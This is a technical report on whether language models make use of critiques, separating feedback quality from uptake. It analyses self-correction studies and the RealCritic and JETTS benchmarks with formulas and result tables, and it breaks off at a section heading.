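# Do language models use the feedback they are given? Measuring uptake of critiques separately from their quality

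## Feedback quality and utilisation as two separate quantities

Large language models often do better on a second attempt than on a first, particularly if someone points out what was wrong. Engineers have turned this into a standard loop. A model attempts a task, and a critic (a person, another model, or the same model under a different prompt) writes a critique in ordinary language, saying what is wrong and perhaps how to fix it. The receiver, the model that made the attempt, then revises its answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such methods, calls these stages initial response generation, feedback and refinement. The loop can stop after one revision or repeat ten times.

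The change in accuracy from the first answer to the last depends on both how good the critique was and how well the receiver used it. Someone who wants to improve the system can't tell from that change alone which of the two to work on.

### Where the loop runs

The simplest use of feedback is to improve an answer before a user sees it. Programmers probably encounter this feedback loop most often. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 93% of the 2,590 developers who responded had seen an AI bot comment on a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Researchers also use the loop during training. In *MulFeRL* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, the model regenerates its answers after verbal feedback, which can point out errors and suggest repairs but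 must not reveal the answer.

Critiques are also used for oversight. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue from OpenAI's experience that AI systems soon produce more code than people can check thoroughly, and they propose automated review as one safeguard. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's review model reads every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive.

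Field numbers like that one are hard to interpret. A positive reaction measures approval of the comment but doesn't show whether anyone fixed the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) comes closer to measuring use by dividing adopted code suggestions by all code suggestions, across 88,011 suggestions from AI agents and 25,673 from human reviewers. Yet a low adoption rate could mean that the suggestions were poor or that developers ignored sound ones. The share of review comments that developers resolve, which *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) tracks, has the same ambiguity. Longer agent tasks add more ambiguity because success depends jointly on planning, tool use, keeping track of state and using feedback, as *Seq@K* (2026) points out.

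The literature has no standard names for the critic and the receiver of feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) calls them the teacher and the student. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) calls them the feedback model and the solver. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon et al., 2023) borrows from medicine and calls the language model the patient of a critic model. Other papers call the critic a judge or evaluator, and the receiver a generator, actor or improver.

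### The terms

*Feedback quality* is how correct, relevant and informative a critique is, regardless of what the receiver does with it. *Utilisation*, or uptake, is how far the receiver turns the usable information in a critique into a better answer.

A receiver can also improve without a critique, because each new attempt is another chance to succeed. Suppose it has an independent one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each try, and a program that checks answers stops it at the first success. Within ten tries it solves 65% of such problems. Real attempts are not independent, but retrying still helps, and a second attempt can also fix a formatting error or benefit from the extra computation. So any claim about feedback needs a *retry baseline*, which is the improvement the receiver makes with the same number of further attempts and no critique. Cupiał and colleagues build one by keeping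 the receiver's earlier attempts in view and replacing the critique with a bare instruction to revise and correct the solution.

They call this condition "self-refinement", which is unfortunate because other papers use that name for a model that critiques its own work. Their baseline also gives the model one bit of true feedback with each request for a correction, because the loop continues only when the answer was wrong.

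*Near-oracle feedback* comes from a critic that can see the correct answer or the grading criteria. Jiang and colleagues give their critic the right answer, and a worked solution where the dataset has one, along with the receiver's past attempts. Feedback of this kind is only near-perfect, because a critic with the answer in hand can still misdiagnose how the receiver went wrong. (The shortfall that persists under such feedback is what they call feedback friction.)

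A critic's feedback may reveal the answer, which is called *leakage*. A model that copies the leaked answer can then appear to have used the critique. Jiang and colleagues search the feedback for the final answer and mask it. In their multiplication tasks they also mask the partial products, because a model given those would only have to add them. Cupiał and colleagues had a separate model check their critics' messages for leaks on two of their four tasks, with one fixed receiver, and it flagged no more than 5% of the messages. Critics that had seen the answer or solution leaked more than critics that had not.

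Finally, receivers start from different places, and one that already solves most problems has little room to gain. *Normalised gain* is the share of initially unsolved problems that are solved by the end:

normalised gain = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy)

In *RefineBench* (Lee and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B went from passing 4.7% of tasks to 48.2% by the fifth turn when given the grading criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 75.8%. The raw gains are close, at 43.5 and 46.3 percentage points, but as a share of the room each model had to improve, they are 46% and 66%. Without the criteria, Llama ended at 4.6% and Gemini at 31.3%, so further attempts alone explain almost none of the improvement. The criteria are not quite a critique, though, because the models still had to work out which ones their answers failed.

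### Four cases

A critique can be good or bad, and the receiver can use it or not.

Cupiał and colleagues give an example of a receiver using a good critique. The task came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The output was a cross built from four copies of a coloured shape. The receiver, Gemma 4 31B, had identified the cross but treated two of its arms as mirror images. The critic, GPT-OSS-120B, identified the arms as rotations and gave the angle for each. The receiver recalculated the dimensions of the rotated pieces and submitted a correct 17-by-17 grid. By the usual standard there was no leakage, since the critic never printed the grid. But most of the work in an ARC puzzle is finding the rule, and the critic supplied it. The example shows that the receiver could carry out a correction, which is part of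 utilisation, though perhaps the easier part.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate a good critique that goes unused with a multiple-choice question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. The critique, generated by GPT-4.1 mini, was that the answer had fixed on one widely known crop and that Llama 4 Scout should look for the cereal that came first. Llama 4 Scout answered wheat again, with much the same reasons. The paper counts this as resistance to feedback, and the receiver did ignore a clear signal that wheat was wrong. But a stricter grader might have marked down the critic as well, because the critique contained no fact that would let a receiver choose among the remaining options.

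In the other two cases, the critique is bad, and the receiver either follows or ignores it. In an insurance-law question from the same paper, the critic repeatedly claimed that the insurer's duty to pay depended on the homeowner's paying her premiums on time, which pointed away from the correct legal theory. A receiver that follows such advice moves further from the answer, so it does better to ignore the feedback and keep its chance of answering correctly.

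When an answer is still wrong after a critique, the model may have ignored a good critique, followed a bad one or ignored a bad one. All three cases count as failures in the score.

### A simple model of the gain

A little arithmetic shows how much this ambiguity can hide. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Let

- w be the share of answers that are wrong at first,
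- q the share of those that get a sound critique,
- u the share the receiver repairs after a sound critique,
- r the share it repairs by a retry alone.

Assume that an unsound critique is worth no more and no less than a retry. Then

Gain = w[q·u + (1 − q)·r]

Here q stands for feedback quality and u for utilisation. Two hypothetical systems each start with 60% of answers wrong (w = 0.6) and correct a tenth of those by retrying (r = 0.1). System A has an excellent critic and a receiver that makes poor use of its feedback. System B has a weak critic and a much more capable receiver.

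| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sound critiques, q | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Share repaired after a sound critique, u | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Gain, in percentage points | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Gain with a perfect critic (q = 1) | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Gain with a better receiver (u = 0.9) | 49.2 | 20.4 |

Both systems rise from 40% to 54.1%, but they would benefit most from different changes. A perfect critic would add less than one point to system A's gain but more than double system B's. Training the receiver to u = 0.9 would more than triple A's gain and add 6.3 points to B's.

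It might seem that a retry baseline would sort this out. It doesn't, and rearranging the formula shows why:

Gain = w·r + w·q·(u − r)

The first term is the retry baseline, which is 6 points for each system. Subtracting it leaves 8.1 points due to the critiques in both cases. Normalised gain is also the same for both systems, at 23.5%. These corrections are worth making, because without them the critiques get credit for gains that come from resampling or a low starting score. But q and (u − r) enter only as a product, so measuring the product cannot determine both. An experiment has to fix or measure one of them separately, for instance by grading the critiques or by making q nearly 1.

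The formula also helps explain an apparent conflict in the literature. Kamoi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the bottleneck was generating feedback, while Cupiał and colleagues concluded in 2026 that a central bottleneck was acting on it. In the model, an extra percentage point of u is worth w·q, and an extra point of q is worth w·(u − r). The 2024 survey drew heavily on work in which models critique themselves. If those critiques are mostly unsound, q is low and improving the receiver helps little. With a good critic, the receiver's limits matter more, so both conclusions can be right about the systems they were based on. An experiment with near-oracle feedback will also tend to identify the receiver as the bottleneck, because its design has removed most of the poor feedback.

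### What the model leaves out

A critique can be partly sound. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures whether a model detects an error, locates it and corrects it. A critique may succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next, or catch one mistake and miss another. In that study, a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors, against 82% for GPT-3.5, yet both corrected their own answers at a higher rate than the stronger DeepSeek model. In any real system, u will depend on how much the critique contains, so q and u are not fully independent. Hard problems presumably also lower both.

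The model also assumes that nobody ever spoils a correct answer. That holds by construction in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues and Cupiał and colleagues, where a checker ends the loop as soon as the answer is right. Most deployed systems have no such checker. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, give the fuller accounting:

Acc₂ = Acc₁·CL + (1 − Acc₁)·CS

Acc₁ and Acc₂ are the accuracies before and after revision. CL (confidence level) is the chance that a correct answer stays correct, and CS (critique score) is the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. The gain model is the special case where CL is 1 and CS equals q·u + (1 − q)·r.

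Yang and colleagues tested eleven models by asking each question a second time, whether or not the first answer was right, without giving a written critique. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. By their formula, it gained about 1.5 percentage points by correcting wrong answers and lost about 3 by changing right ones. Llama 3 8B gained 13 points and lost 6, so its accuracy rose. The share of wrong answers corrected by re-asking alone ranged from 3.7% to 48.1% across the eleven models, which is a good reason not to assume a value for r.

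Prompting a model to be more critical of its work does not avoid the losses. On average over three benchmarks, such a prompt raised Llama 3 8B's CS from 29.3% to 48.7% but cut its CL from 90.9% to 67.8%. At those rates, the prompt raises final accuracy only if more than about 54% of the initial answers were wrong.

Written feedback can also make a model's output worse. In the translation experiments in *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), average quality fell from 83.46 to 82.13 after one round of feedback and revision, and stronger translators often over-edited work that was already good. Some of this decline may come from wrong feedback, which is assumed to be harmless in the gain model.

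Repeating the loop compounds any losses. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same equation to every round, holding CL and CS constant. Accuracy then converges to CS / (1 − CL + CS), the point where gains and losses cancel. With GPT-4 Turbo's GSM8K figures, this is about 88%, well below the starting accuracy.

### A theoretical version of the distinction

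In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (first released as *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*), Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study when an agent can learn from text alone. After each action, the agent receives text feedback but never sees its reward. Both the rewards and the feedback are determined by a hypothesis η*, the true description of the environment. The agent learns by ruling out hypotheses that don't fit the feedback it has read.

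Their guarantee rests on three conditions.

1. The true hypothesis is among the candidates the agent can consider, and the agent can tell which actions a given hypothesis would reward.
2. The agent can interpret feedback. Formally, it has a function ℓ(a, o, η) that is 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with feedback o on action a, and positive otherwise.
3. The feedback is unbiased: averaged over the feedback an environment produces, no rival hypothesis fits better than the true one.

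Under these conditions, the HELiX algorithm's total shortfall from the best possible reward grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average shortfall goes to zero. The third condition mainly concerns what this report calls feedback quality. The first two concern the receiver and usefully separate two parts of utilisation, because an agent may understand a criticism perfectly and still fail if it cannot conceive of the right answer.

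The paper also quantifies how informative feedback is. Consider a task that requires finding a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, each drawn from a set of |S| possibilities. If the feedback only reveals whether the whole chain is right, the difficulty grows as |S| to the power L. Pointing to the first wrong step reduces it to |S|·L, and correcting that step reduces it to L. Showing the full solution, which an experimenter would call leakage, makes it constant. With ten possibilities per step and five steps, the difficulties are 100,000, 50, 5 and 1, ignoring constant factors. All four kinds of feedback are true, so a yes-or-no label for soundness misses most of the differences between them.

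There is some evidence that how an agent interprets feedback matters even when the source of feedback is fixed. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, Xu and colleagues compared a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that settled on one hypothesis per turn with a HELiX version that sampled several and weighed actions against all of them. The HELiX version collected more reward, but it also used more computation, and two games are a small test. The theory concerns an agent exploring one environment over many rounds, which is a different setting from a model revising a single essay.

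The three conditions do not separate quality from utilisation as cleanly as they appear to. Xu and colleagues define the information in feedback as whatever the agent can extract from it, and their test for unbiased feedback uses the agent's own function ℓ. In their example, an agent guesses coin tosses, and the feedback might be only "miss" or might add that the coin seems to favour tails. The longer message is more informative only to an agent whose ℓ takes account of the extra words. On this definition, a critique's information content depends on the agent reading it, so a critic that looks strong when tested with one agent may look weak with another.

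## RealCritic: scoring a critique by the correction that follows

Critiques are hard to grade automatically because a good one can take many forms. Early benchmarks for critics avoided this problem by grading only the verdict. The critic reads a question and a proposed solution, writes an analysis, and ends by judging the solution right or wrong. The critique passes if that verdict is correct. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark of this kind called CriticBench, and Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) built another with the same name.

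Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *RealCritic* that a critic can reach the right verdict with a worthless analysis. They have the critic also correct the solution, and grade the critique by whether the corrected answer is right.

### Grading the verdict

Lin and colleagues collected about 3,800 solutions to problems from 15 datasets, covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and simple algorithmic tasks. They score a critic on how well it picks out the wrong solutions, using F1, a kind of average of precision and recall:

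precision = wrong solutions flagged / all solutions flagged

recall = wrong solutions flagged / all wrong solutions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Random guessing scores 50.8 out of 100 on this scale, and GPT-4 scored between 78.8 and 86.0 depending on the prompt. Weaker models were erratic. About 52% of the solutions were wrong, but Vicuna-13B flagged 22% when asked only for a verdict and under 5% when also asked for an analysis.

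Lin and colleagues knew that a verdict is a crude stand-in for a critique. They defend using one by arguing that detailed marking criteria suit only particular tasks, that reliable human marking is expensive, and that GPT-4 has its own biases as a marker and could hardly mark itself. They add that in reasoning tasks, judging whether there is an error at all matters most.

Tang and colleagues checked how much this misses. They took 100 math problems from Lin and colleagues' benchmark, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write critiques, and asked graduate students in technical subjects to judge the critiques.

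| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

So 81.3% of the critiques had a correct verdict and would pass, but 26.0% of all critiques had a correct verdict and a poor analysis. That is about 32% of those that passed (26.0/81.3). The paper's introduction says instead that about 30% of low-quality critiques pass as good ones, but the table puts that figure at 86% (26.0/30.1). With a sample this small, the 32% could easily be off by ten points, but poor analyses are clearly not rare among the critiques that pass.

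The "verdict wrong" column rates 78% of critiques as good, but this figure is an artefact of the marking rules. When the verdict was wrong, the students could mark a critique down only if its analysis contradicted its verdict. A critique that praised a wrong solution from start to finish therefore counted as high-quality.

Tang and colleagues put *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) in the same category, which is only partly fair. *CriticEval* does compare the critic's numerical rating of a response with human ratings, but it also uses GPT-4 to mark the text of the critique against a reference critique that people have revised. GPT-4's marks had a correlation of 0.66 with human marks with the reference and 0.47 without it, compared with 0.79 for the average human. This measures feedback quality directly, though it needs a reference for every response.

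### How the method works

Tang and colleagues need no reference critique, only questions with known answers. Their procedure has four steps.

1. The model under test receives a question and an initial solution.
2. It checks the solution step by step, stops at the first error, and explains the error's nature and cause.
3. In the same reply it writes a corrected solution, which keeps the steps before the error and continues from there. If it found no error, it restates the answer.
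4. A checker compares the final answer with the known one.

The score is the expected share of correct final answers:

score = E[ 1(y_correction is correct) ], where (y_critique, y_correction) ~ P(x, s, I_critic)

Here x is the question, s is the initial solution, and I_critic is the instruction to critique and correct. P is the distribution of the model's outputs given these three. The same model writes both the critique and the correction in a single sample, and only the correction counts toward the score.

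In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many lawns three people can mow together in two hours. Two of them take 48 minutes per lawn and the third takes 24. The model first calculated a separate total for each person, rounded the halves down, and answered 9. In its critique, it noted that people working together can share a lawn, so the halves count. The model then added the three rates, got one lawn every 12 minutes, and answered 10. The critique deserves credit for the correct answer because it identified the error that the model then fixed.

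Tang and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that a critique is usually a step towards improving an answer, so its value lies in the better answer that results. They borrow terms from control theory, calling verdict grading "open-loop", because nothing that happens after the critique affects its grade, and their own method "closed-loop". Earlier work by Lin and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues also measured corrected answers, but treated correction as a separate skill.

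The benchmark has 2,093 items from eight datasets. Five contain open-ended mathematics problems, from school exercises to Olympiad level: GSM8K, MATH, College Math, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench. The other three, ARC-Challenge, GPQA-diamond and MMLU-STEM, are multiple-choice and mostly cover science. Tang and colleagues test models in three modes.

- In *self-critique*, the initial solution is the model's own.
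- In *cross-critique*, it comes from a pool of other models. About half of these solutions are right, so a critic that approves everything scores about 50%.
- In *iterative critique*, a follow-up prompt challenges the model to say whether it is sure and demands a fresh analysis, for several rounds.

Tang and colleagues chose cross-critique solutions that are hard to judge. Where several models got a question wrong, they kept the strongest model's attempt, because it usually contains more reasoning to examine. Where several got it right, they kept the weakest model's, because its steps are more likely to be muddled. The pool included 70B-class Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, and models from those families were also tested, so some models probably critiqued their own errors in the cross-critique setting.

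Tang and colleagues saw that a model might skip the critique and solve the problem again. They wrote the prompt to discourage this and designed a check in which another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rejects any reply that solves the problem before critiquing, or that identifies errors but then gives its own solution instead of correcting them. Human annotators found that 98 of the 100 replies they reviewed followed the required format, so Tang and colleagues made the check optional in scoring.

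### Results for the models of 2024

The table gives average accuracy over the eight datasets. "Direct" is the model's accuracy when it simply answers the question.

| Model | Direct | Self-critique | Change | Cross-critique | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | −4.3 | 55.8 | +5.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | −1.8 | 61.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | −5.1 | 58.7 | +8.7 |
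| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | −2.9 | 57.2 | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | −4.6 | 55.1 | +5.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | +3.3 | 65.6 | +15.6 |

o1-mini, an early reasoning model trained to think at length before answering, leads in both critique modes. The other five, which Tang and colleagues call classical models, all ended below their own direct score after self-critique. They typically repaired few of their wrong answers (usually under 5 points' worth) and often lost more than 10 points by changing right ones.

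Most of the net loss comes from two multiple-choice sets. GPT-4o lost 17.4 points on MMLU-STEM and 10.0 on GPQA, but no more than 2.3 on any of the mathematics sets. Even o1-mini lost 28.0 points on MMLU-STEM and 23.1 on GPQA. The critique prompt introduces every item as a math problem, which may have caused part of the loss on science questions.

o1-mini's gain in self-critique is shakier than its lead in the table. The two biggest contributions are 24.0 points on College Math and 19.4 on ARC, and in both cases its direct score is suspiciously low. It scored 20.1% on College Math, where every other model scored between 40% and 46%, and 68.1% on ARC, where the others scored at least 86.7%. After self-critique it was level with them. Without those two datasets, its average change is −2.9 points, slightly worse than Mistral Large's −2.1. It did still gain 8.5 points on average over the other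 four mathematics sets, which no classical model came near.

One possible explanation is that the checker could not read some of o1-mini's first answers, and the critique prompt's stricter format fixed this. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) split the change in accuracy after self-revision into a part from answers that were readable both times and a part from answers whose readability changed. The second part was larger in the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable first answers were common. In a smaller test with two much bigger models, total gains reached 27.5 points while the net change among readable answers was zero. They did not test o1-mini, so this explanation remains a suspicion for RealCritic.

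o1-mini beats the next model by 4.6 points on cross-critique, where scores don't depend on the direct baseline. Tang and colleagues also gave three of the classical models only wrong solutions, so approving a solution could not raise a model's score. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 41.5% of them on average, Qwen2.5 72B 39.7% and its mathematics version 37.5%. The models did well on ARC and GSM8K (up to 85.3%) and badly on Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench, where all three stayed below 20%.

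Further rounds rarely helped. The improvement over the initial solutions shrank steadily for Llama, Mistral and the Qwen mathematics model, stayed level for Qwen2.5 72B, and held up best for o1-mini.

### Self-critique before and since

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that self-critique can lower accuracy. It re-examined several methods that seemed to show models improving their own reasoning, some of which used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds, and on a set of common-sense questions it fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of GSM8K. Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was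 correct, which attributes the failure to the critic.

Huang and colleagues found two other sources of false gains. One was extra computation. A debate between copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The other was a weak initial prompt. In a constrained writing task, earlier work had explained the requirements better in the feedback prompt than in the original one. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. Tang and colleagues compare self-critique with a single direct answer, so their design does not rule out either problem.

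Every model in the RealCritic table dates from 2024 or earlier, and results for newer models are mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models without outside feedback. All five improved on Boolean satisfiability, the task of finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, where answers are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Haiku corrected 12.75% of the items but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, while DeepSeek V3.1 gained 3.75 points overall. These comparisons have no retry baseline either.

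Other tests of reasoning models are less encouraging. In *RefineBench*, proprietary reasoning models revised their answers over five turns without seeing the grading criteria, and their scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. In *RefCritic* (2025), self-critique added little to a majority-voting baseline, or made results worse, for three strong open models on a competition mathematics set. It seems likely that newer models can use self-critique where they can easily verify an answer, and that elsewhere the old finding still mostly holds.

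### What the score joins together

RealCritic's score depends on how well the model critiques, whether it acts on its own critique, and whether it can solve the problem. A hypothetical example shows how a model can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

Suppose two models each critique the same 100 cross-critique items, 50 of which have a right solution. Model A writes "Step 1 is incorrect" every time, then works out the problem from scratch and gets 80 right. Model B approves every right solution and explains every error accurately, but it is weak at math and can repair only 20 of the 50 wrong solutions. A scores 80 and B scores 70, even though B's critiques are excellent and A's contain nothing that another model or a person could use. Grading the verdicts would have revealed the problem with A, because half its verdicts are false. The format check might have revealed it too if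 it had been part of the scoring.

The paper's figures suggest that this is a practical worry. A model's direct score is roughly what it would get by ignoring the supplied solution and writing no critique, and for four of the six models it is higher than the cross-critique score. GPT-4o scores 5.1 points above the 50% baseline on cross-critique, but would have scored 8.6 points above it by simply answering the questions. Lin and colleagues had seen something similar. GPT-4 answered 74.3% of their questions correctly from scratch and 70.0% when critiquing and correcting other models' answers, while GPT-3.5 fell from 62.7% to 51.2%. A supplied solution can evidently mislead a model that would have done better alone.

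For correct solutions, the new measure is also closer to verdict grading than it appears. A model that judges the solution "correct" restates the answer and gets credit, regardless of its analysis. RealCritic would therefore also pass a critique that approves a correct solution while claiming to find an error in it, which is one of the faults the graduate students looked for.

Model B also has real counterparts, such as Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically to critique. It scored 65.3 on Lin and colleagues' verdict test, against 51.4 for GPT-3.5 with the same type of prompt. A small specialist like this is probably a much weaker solver than GPT-3.5, so a score based on its own corrections would understate its skill at critiquing.

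Self-critique scores are also hard to compare across models, because each model corrects a different set of errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* hypothesizes that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder to fix. If so, a model's low repair rate may partly reflect good first attempts.

The measure is still useful for choosing a single model to check and repair solutions, because Tang and colleagues measure how often the final answer is right. They also argue, reasonably, that a critique's worth lies in the improvement it brings, but that improvement has to happen in whoever will receive the critique. If a person or a different model will read it, the critic's own ability to finish the problem is irrelevant. In terms of the earlier gain model, q, u and r here all belong to one language model, and the score cannot separate them.

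Keeping the receiver fixed while changing the critic helps. JETTS, another benchmark, does this by giving a judge's critique to another model. Lan and colleagues had already run a small version of this comparison in 2024, in which two receivers revised the same mathematics and coding answers after feedback from three sources. The table shows the percentage of revised answers that passed.

| Source of feedback | Receiver: InternLM2 20B | Receiver: Llama 2 70B |
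|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| InternLM2 20B | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| Human-revised | 50.5 | 42.3 |

Within each column, only the critic changes, so the differences come from the feedback. Lan and colleagues also included a control that RealCritic lacks, in which models revise without feedback. Averaged over the models they tested, 14.4% of revisions on these tasks passed with no feedback, slightly more than the 13.0% that passed with the model's own feedback. With human-revised feedback, 43.7% passed, but some of that gain may come from answers leaking into the feedback, because GPT-4 drafted it with the correct answers in view.

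## JETTS: giving a judge's critique to another model

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates another model's answers. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), the judge usually receives one answer, a pair or a longer list, along with the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a verdict, such as a score or a ranking, and may add an explanation or suggestions for improvement. The judge can be a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt or a model trained specifically for judging.

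In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge can also help another model, the receiver, give better answers. Their benchmark, JETTS, has three tasks. In reranking, the receiver writes ten answers and the judge picks the best. In beam search, the judge repeatedly chooses among partly written answers, and the receiver continues only the chosen ones. In critique-based refinement, the receiver reads the judge's critique and revises its answer. The judge and the receiver are different models, whereas in RealCritic one model both writes the critique and revises the answer.

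### How a refinement run works

1. The receiver writes a first answer by greedy decoding, which means taking the most likely next word (strictly, the next token) at every step.
2. The judge reads the question and the answer, writes a critique and gives a score.
3. The receiver gets the question, its current answer, the score and the critique, and writes a revision.
4. The judge critiques the revision, and the cycle repeats for up to nine revisions.
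5. The judge reranks the first answer and all the revisions, and the benchmark grades its top choice.

Under the stopping rule in its prompt, the receiver should reply "No revision needed." if the judge has not identified any area for improvement, and otherwise follow the judge's recommendation. No outside checker ends the loop when the answer is correct, so a run can stop on a wrong answer or continue after a correct one. Whether it stops depends on what the judge wrote and how the receiver reads it.

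The judge's own prompt requests "comprehensive feedback on the response quality" and a score from 1 to 5, but never mentions that another model will act on the feedback. The sample prompts use the same criteria for every question. According to *CriticGen* (2026), judges often work this way, from criteria set for a whole task or scenario. Its own method instead writes a separate rubric for each question and answer.

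### Two comparisons and the smaller ratio

A refinement run can produce ten answers, so Zhou and colleagues compare it with two simpler ways of using the receiver. One is to keep the greedy answer. The other is to let the same judge rerank ten answers, consisting of the greedy one and nine that the receiver sampled with some randomness. The comparisons give two ratios:

ratio over greedy = refined score / greedy score

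ratio over reranked = refined score / reranked score

The *effective improvement ratio* is the smaller of the two. Refinement has to beat both alternatives to score above 1.

In an invented example, a receiver scores 60 with greedy decoding, 66 after reranking and 63 after refinement. The ratio over greedy is 63/60 = 1.05, a 5% improvement. The ratio over reranked, which is also the effective ratio here, is 63/66 = 0.955, so refinement did worse than reranking when both were allowed ten answers.

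An effective ratio below 1 therefore doesn't mean that the critiques did harm. If the critiques had changed nothing in this example, the refined score would have stayed at 60 and the effective ratio would have been 60/66, or 0.909.

### Results

Six of the ten judges in JETTS can critique a single answer: three sizes of SFR-Judge, two of Prometheus 2, and Themis. The other four only compare pairs of answers, so Zhou and colleagues left them out of this task. The models receiving the critiques were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 32B and 72B. SFR-Judge 8B and 70B are further-trained versions of the two Llama models, so some pairings come close to self-critique.

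The eight datasets contain 5,941 items. GSM8K, CHAMP and the hardest level of MATH cover mathematics. HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench cover programming. AlpacaEval and IFEval test how well a model follows instructions.

The first two columns of figures in the table are averages of the 32 ratios in the paper's appendix, one ratio for each combination of dataset and receiver. The last column is the published leaderboard score.

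| Judge | Refined over greedy | Refined over reranked | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis 8B | 1.000 | 1.025 | 0.996 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 1.002 | 1.019 | 0.976 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 1.029 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.941 |

No judge reached 1.0. Two averaged at least 1 on each ratio separately but still scored below 1.0, because Zhou and colleagues take the smaller ratio in each combination before averaging.

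The leaderboard is a poor guide to which judge writes the best critiques. Its top three judges are also the three worst rerankers of the six. On the paper's reranking scale, 0 matches greedy decoding and 1 means always picking the best of the ten answers. Themis scored −0.149 and the two Prometheus models −0.107 and −0.079, so their reranking gave them a low standard to beat. SFR-Judge 70B had a higher standard to beat because its reranking scored 0.171. Its critiques produced the largest average gain over greedy decoding, 2.9%, but it ranked fourth on the leaderboard. If its critiques had never prompted a revision, its effective ratio would have been about 0.93.

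Themis came close to 1.0 largely by leaving answers as they were. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, its critiques changed each receiver's score by less than half a point. SFR-Judge 8B lowered the scores of the same four receivers on the same problems by 5.8 to 8.2 points. The first answers were identical, so the difference must come from the judge. The last revisions scored just as badly as the answers SFR-Judge 8B finally chose, so its choice among the candidates doesn't explain the drop. For these receivers, SFR-Judge 8B's feedback was worse than Themis's.

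One dataset, AlpacaEval, accounts for roughly 40% to 70% of each judge's overall shortfall from 1.0. AlpacaEval reports how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a grader, prefers a model's answer to one by GPT-4 Turbo. Reranking is unusually effective on this dataset. With SFR-Judge 70B, it raised Llama 8B's win rate from 27.3% to 40.5%, while refinement raised it to 30.2%.

With the same pair of models on the harder MATH problems, Llama 8B scored 24.7% with greedy decoding, 29.8% after refinement and 36.7% after reranking. Refinement with critiques added about 5 points, while reranking ten samples added 12. Perfect selection would have reached only 32.2% from the first answers and their revisions, compared with 53.5% from the ten samples. Even with perfect selection, refinement would have scored below the judge's actual reranking.

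Averaged over judges and receivers, refinement did not meaningfully beat both greedy decoding and reranking on any dataset. It sometimes did for individual pairs. For example, on CHAMP, a set of 270 competition problems, one judge-receiver pair solved 79 with greedy decoding, 92 with reranking and 98 with refinement.

### Few revisions, and small ones

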